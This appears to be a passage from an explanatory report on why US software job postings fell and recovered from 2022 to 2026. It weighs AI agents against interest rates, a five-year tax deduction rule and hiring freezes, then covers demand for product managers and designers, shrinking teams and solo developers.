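AI isn't the only explanation for the fall in software job postings. About 59 per cent of the fall between February 2022 and October 2026 had already happened when ChatGPT appeared, and at launch ChatGPT could not build software on its own. Malo and colleagues cite changes in hiring, interest rates and US tax rules as alternative causes.

Many software companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when demand for online services was high and borrowing was cheap. From March 2022, the US central bank raised its main interest rate from near zero to more than 5 per cent in about sixteen months. Higher rates make software projects less attractive because companies pay developers now for income that may arrive years later. The bank began cutting rates in September 2024, a few months before job postings started to recover.

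The tax rules changed at almost the same times. Until 2022, a company could deduct the full cost of developing software in the year it spent the money. From 2022, it had to spread the deduction for work done in the United States over five years, starting midway through the first year. A young company that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers could deduct only $100,000 that year, so it owed tax on $900,000 of profit even though it had only broken even. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025.

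Unlike AI alone, both explanations fit the fall as well as the recovery. They may also account for part of the change in investment shares. Under the five-year rule, a company that built its own software had to wait for most of its deduction, while one that paid for a subscription could usually deduct the fee at once. This would have favoured buying over building from 2022 to 2024, regardless of what agents could do.

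Taxes explain the fall in young developers' employment less well, because a company deducts developers' pay in the same way whatever their age. A hiring freeze explains it better, since it hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already have one. In a weak market, employers can also ask for more experience without paying more. Fortune (2026) calls this "experience creep" and reports that it is particularly strong in technology, though an expert it quotes considers the effect very hard to separate from that of AI. As hiring recovers, young developers' employment should recover too if the slump is the main cause but stay low if AI is, so figures from the next year or two should help separate the two.

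### Which roles are in demand

If deciding what to build has become the bottleneck, companies should want more product managers, who decide what a product should do and for whom. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) partly supports this. In November 2026, openings for product managers at more than 9,000 technology companies were at their highest in nearly four years. They had risen by 56 per cent since the start of 2023, compared with 43 per cent for engineers. Engineering openings grew by only 2.5 per cent over the latest year, after 15 per cent in 2025 and 29 per cent in 2024.

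Designers are the exception, as Rachitsky reports that demand for them was at a record low. If usability were also holding back finished software, that demand should have risen too. Companies may believe that agents now design well enough, or they may be leaving design to product managers. Given how the agents did on accessibility and on Nielsen Norman Group's redesign, companies could also be making a mistake that will take time to affect sales.

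Job openings don't always lead to hires, either. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Hiring of product managers was also flat or falling, although their share of hiring across five core roles grew from 16 per cent in 2021 to 21 per cent. Rachitsky attributes the gap between openings and hires to good candidates becoming harder to find, but companies could equally be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

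Engineering openings at these companies have stalled, while software postings on Indeed are rising. Rachitsky's figures cover technology companies worldwide and Indeed's cover all kinds of employers in the United States, so banks, hospitals and manufacturers may be doing more of the new hiring. That would fit a move towards building software in-house with developers rather than without them, but neither source's breakdown is detailed enough to confirm this.

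### Smaller teams and builders who aren't engineers

Some companies report needing fewer people for each project. In McKinsey's *AI-powered software development*, an interview with three of the firm's consultants, one says that teams of eight or nine are shrinking to three or four, and that the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester are starting to merge. Another describes an experiment at a software company in which two ordinary teams working together took four weeks to do a redesign, while a squad of one product manager and three developers took four days. The squad had a quarter as many people and took about a fifth as long, so it used about a twentieth of the working time.

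AI probably accounts for only part of the gains. The squad was also free of the company's normal procedures, and a group of four has only six pairs of people who may need to agree, compared with 120 in a group of sixteen. In the 1970s, Brooks made a similar point about large teams. The consultants don't say how the company chose the squad's members, whether the result was as good, or who maintained it afterwards. They report that the gains shrink when companies try to repeat them with hundreds of developers, because planning and security reviews still take as long as before.

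A smaller team doesn't necessarily mean fewer developers overall. If a company needs four people per project instead of eight but starts twice as many projects, it employs as many developers as before. However, companies may not have that many projects worth doing.

Examples of people outside engineering putting software into use are still mostly single cases, like the one at Emerson College. Malo and colleagues cite another at Lucid, where the product team compared commercial tools for researching customer accounts and then built its own, called Archie. Lucid makes diagramming software, so the team had ready access to engineers. The published account describes usage costs, code review, security work and uncertainty about maintenance, much the same items as in the cost formula.

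More people seem to be working alone. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the share of respondents in an organisation of one rose from 3.9 to 10.5 per cent in a year. The company suggests that agents let developers do without a team. But it also reports that the share of freelancers, contractors and self-employed people stayed about the same, so part of the rise may come from how people answered the question. Some respondents may also be working alone because they could not find a job.

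Job cuts have been much less common than forecast. In 2025, 32 per cent of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's total workforce within a year. In 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues found that only 14 per cent reported such a reduction, and two thirds reported little or no change. Thirty-nine per cent now expect a reduction in the coming year.
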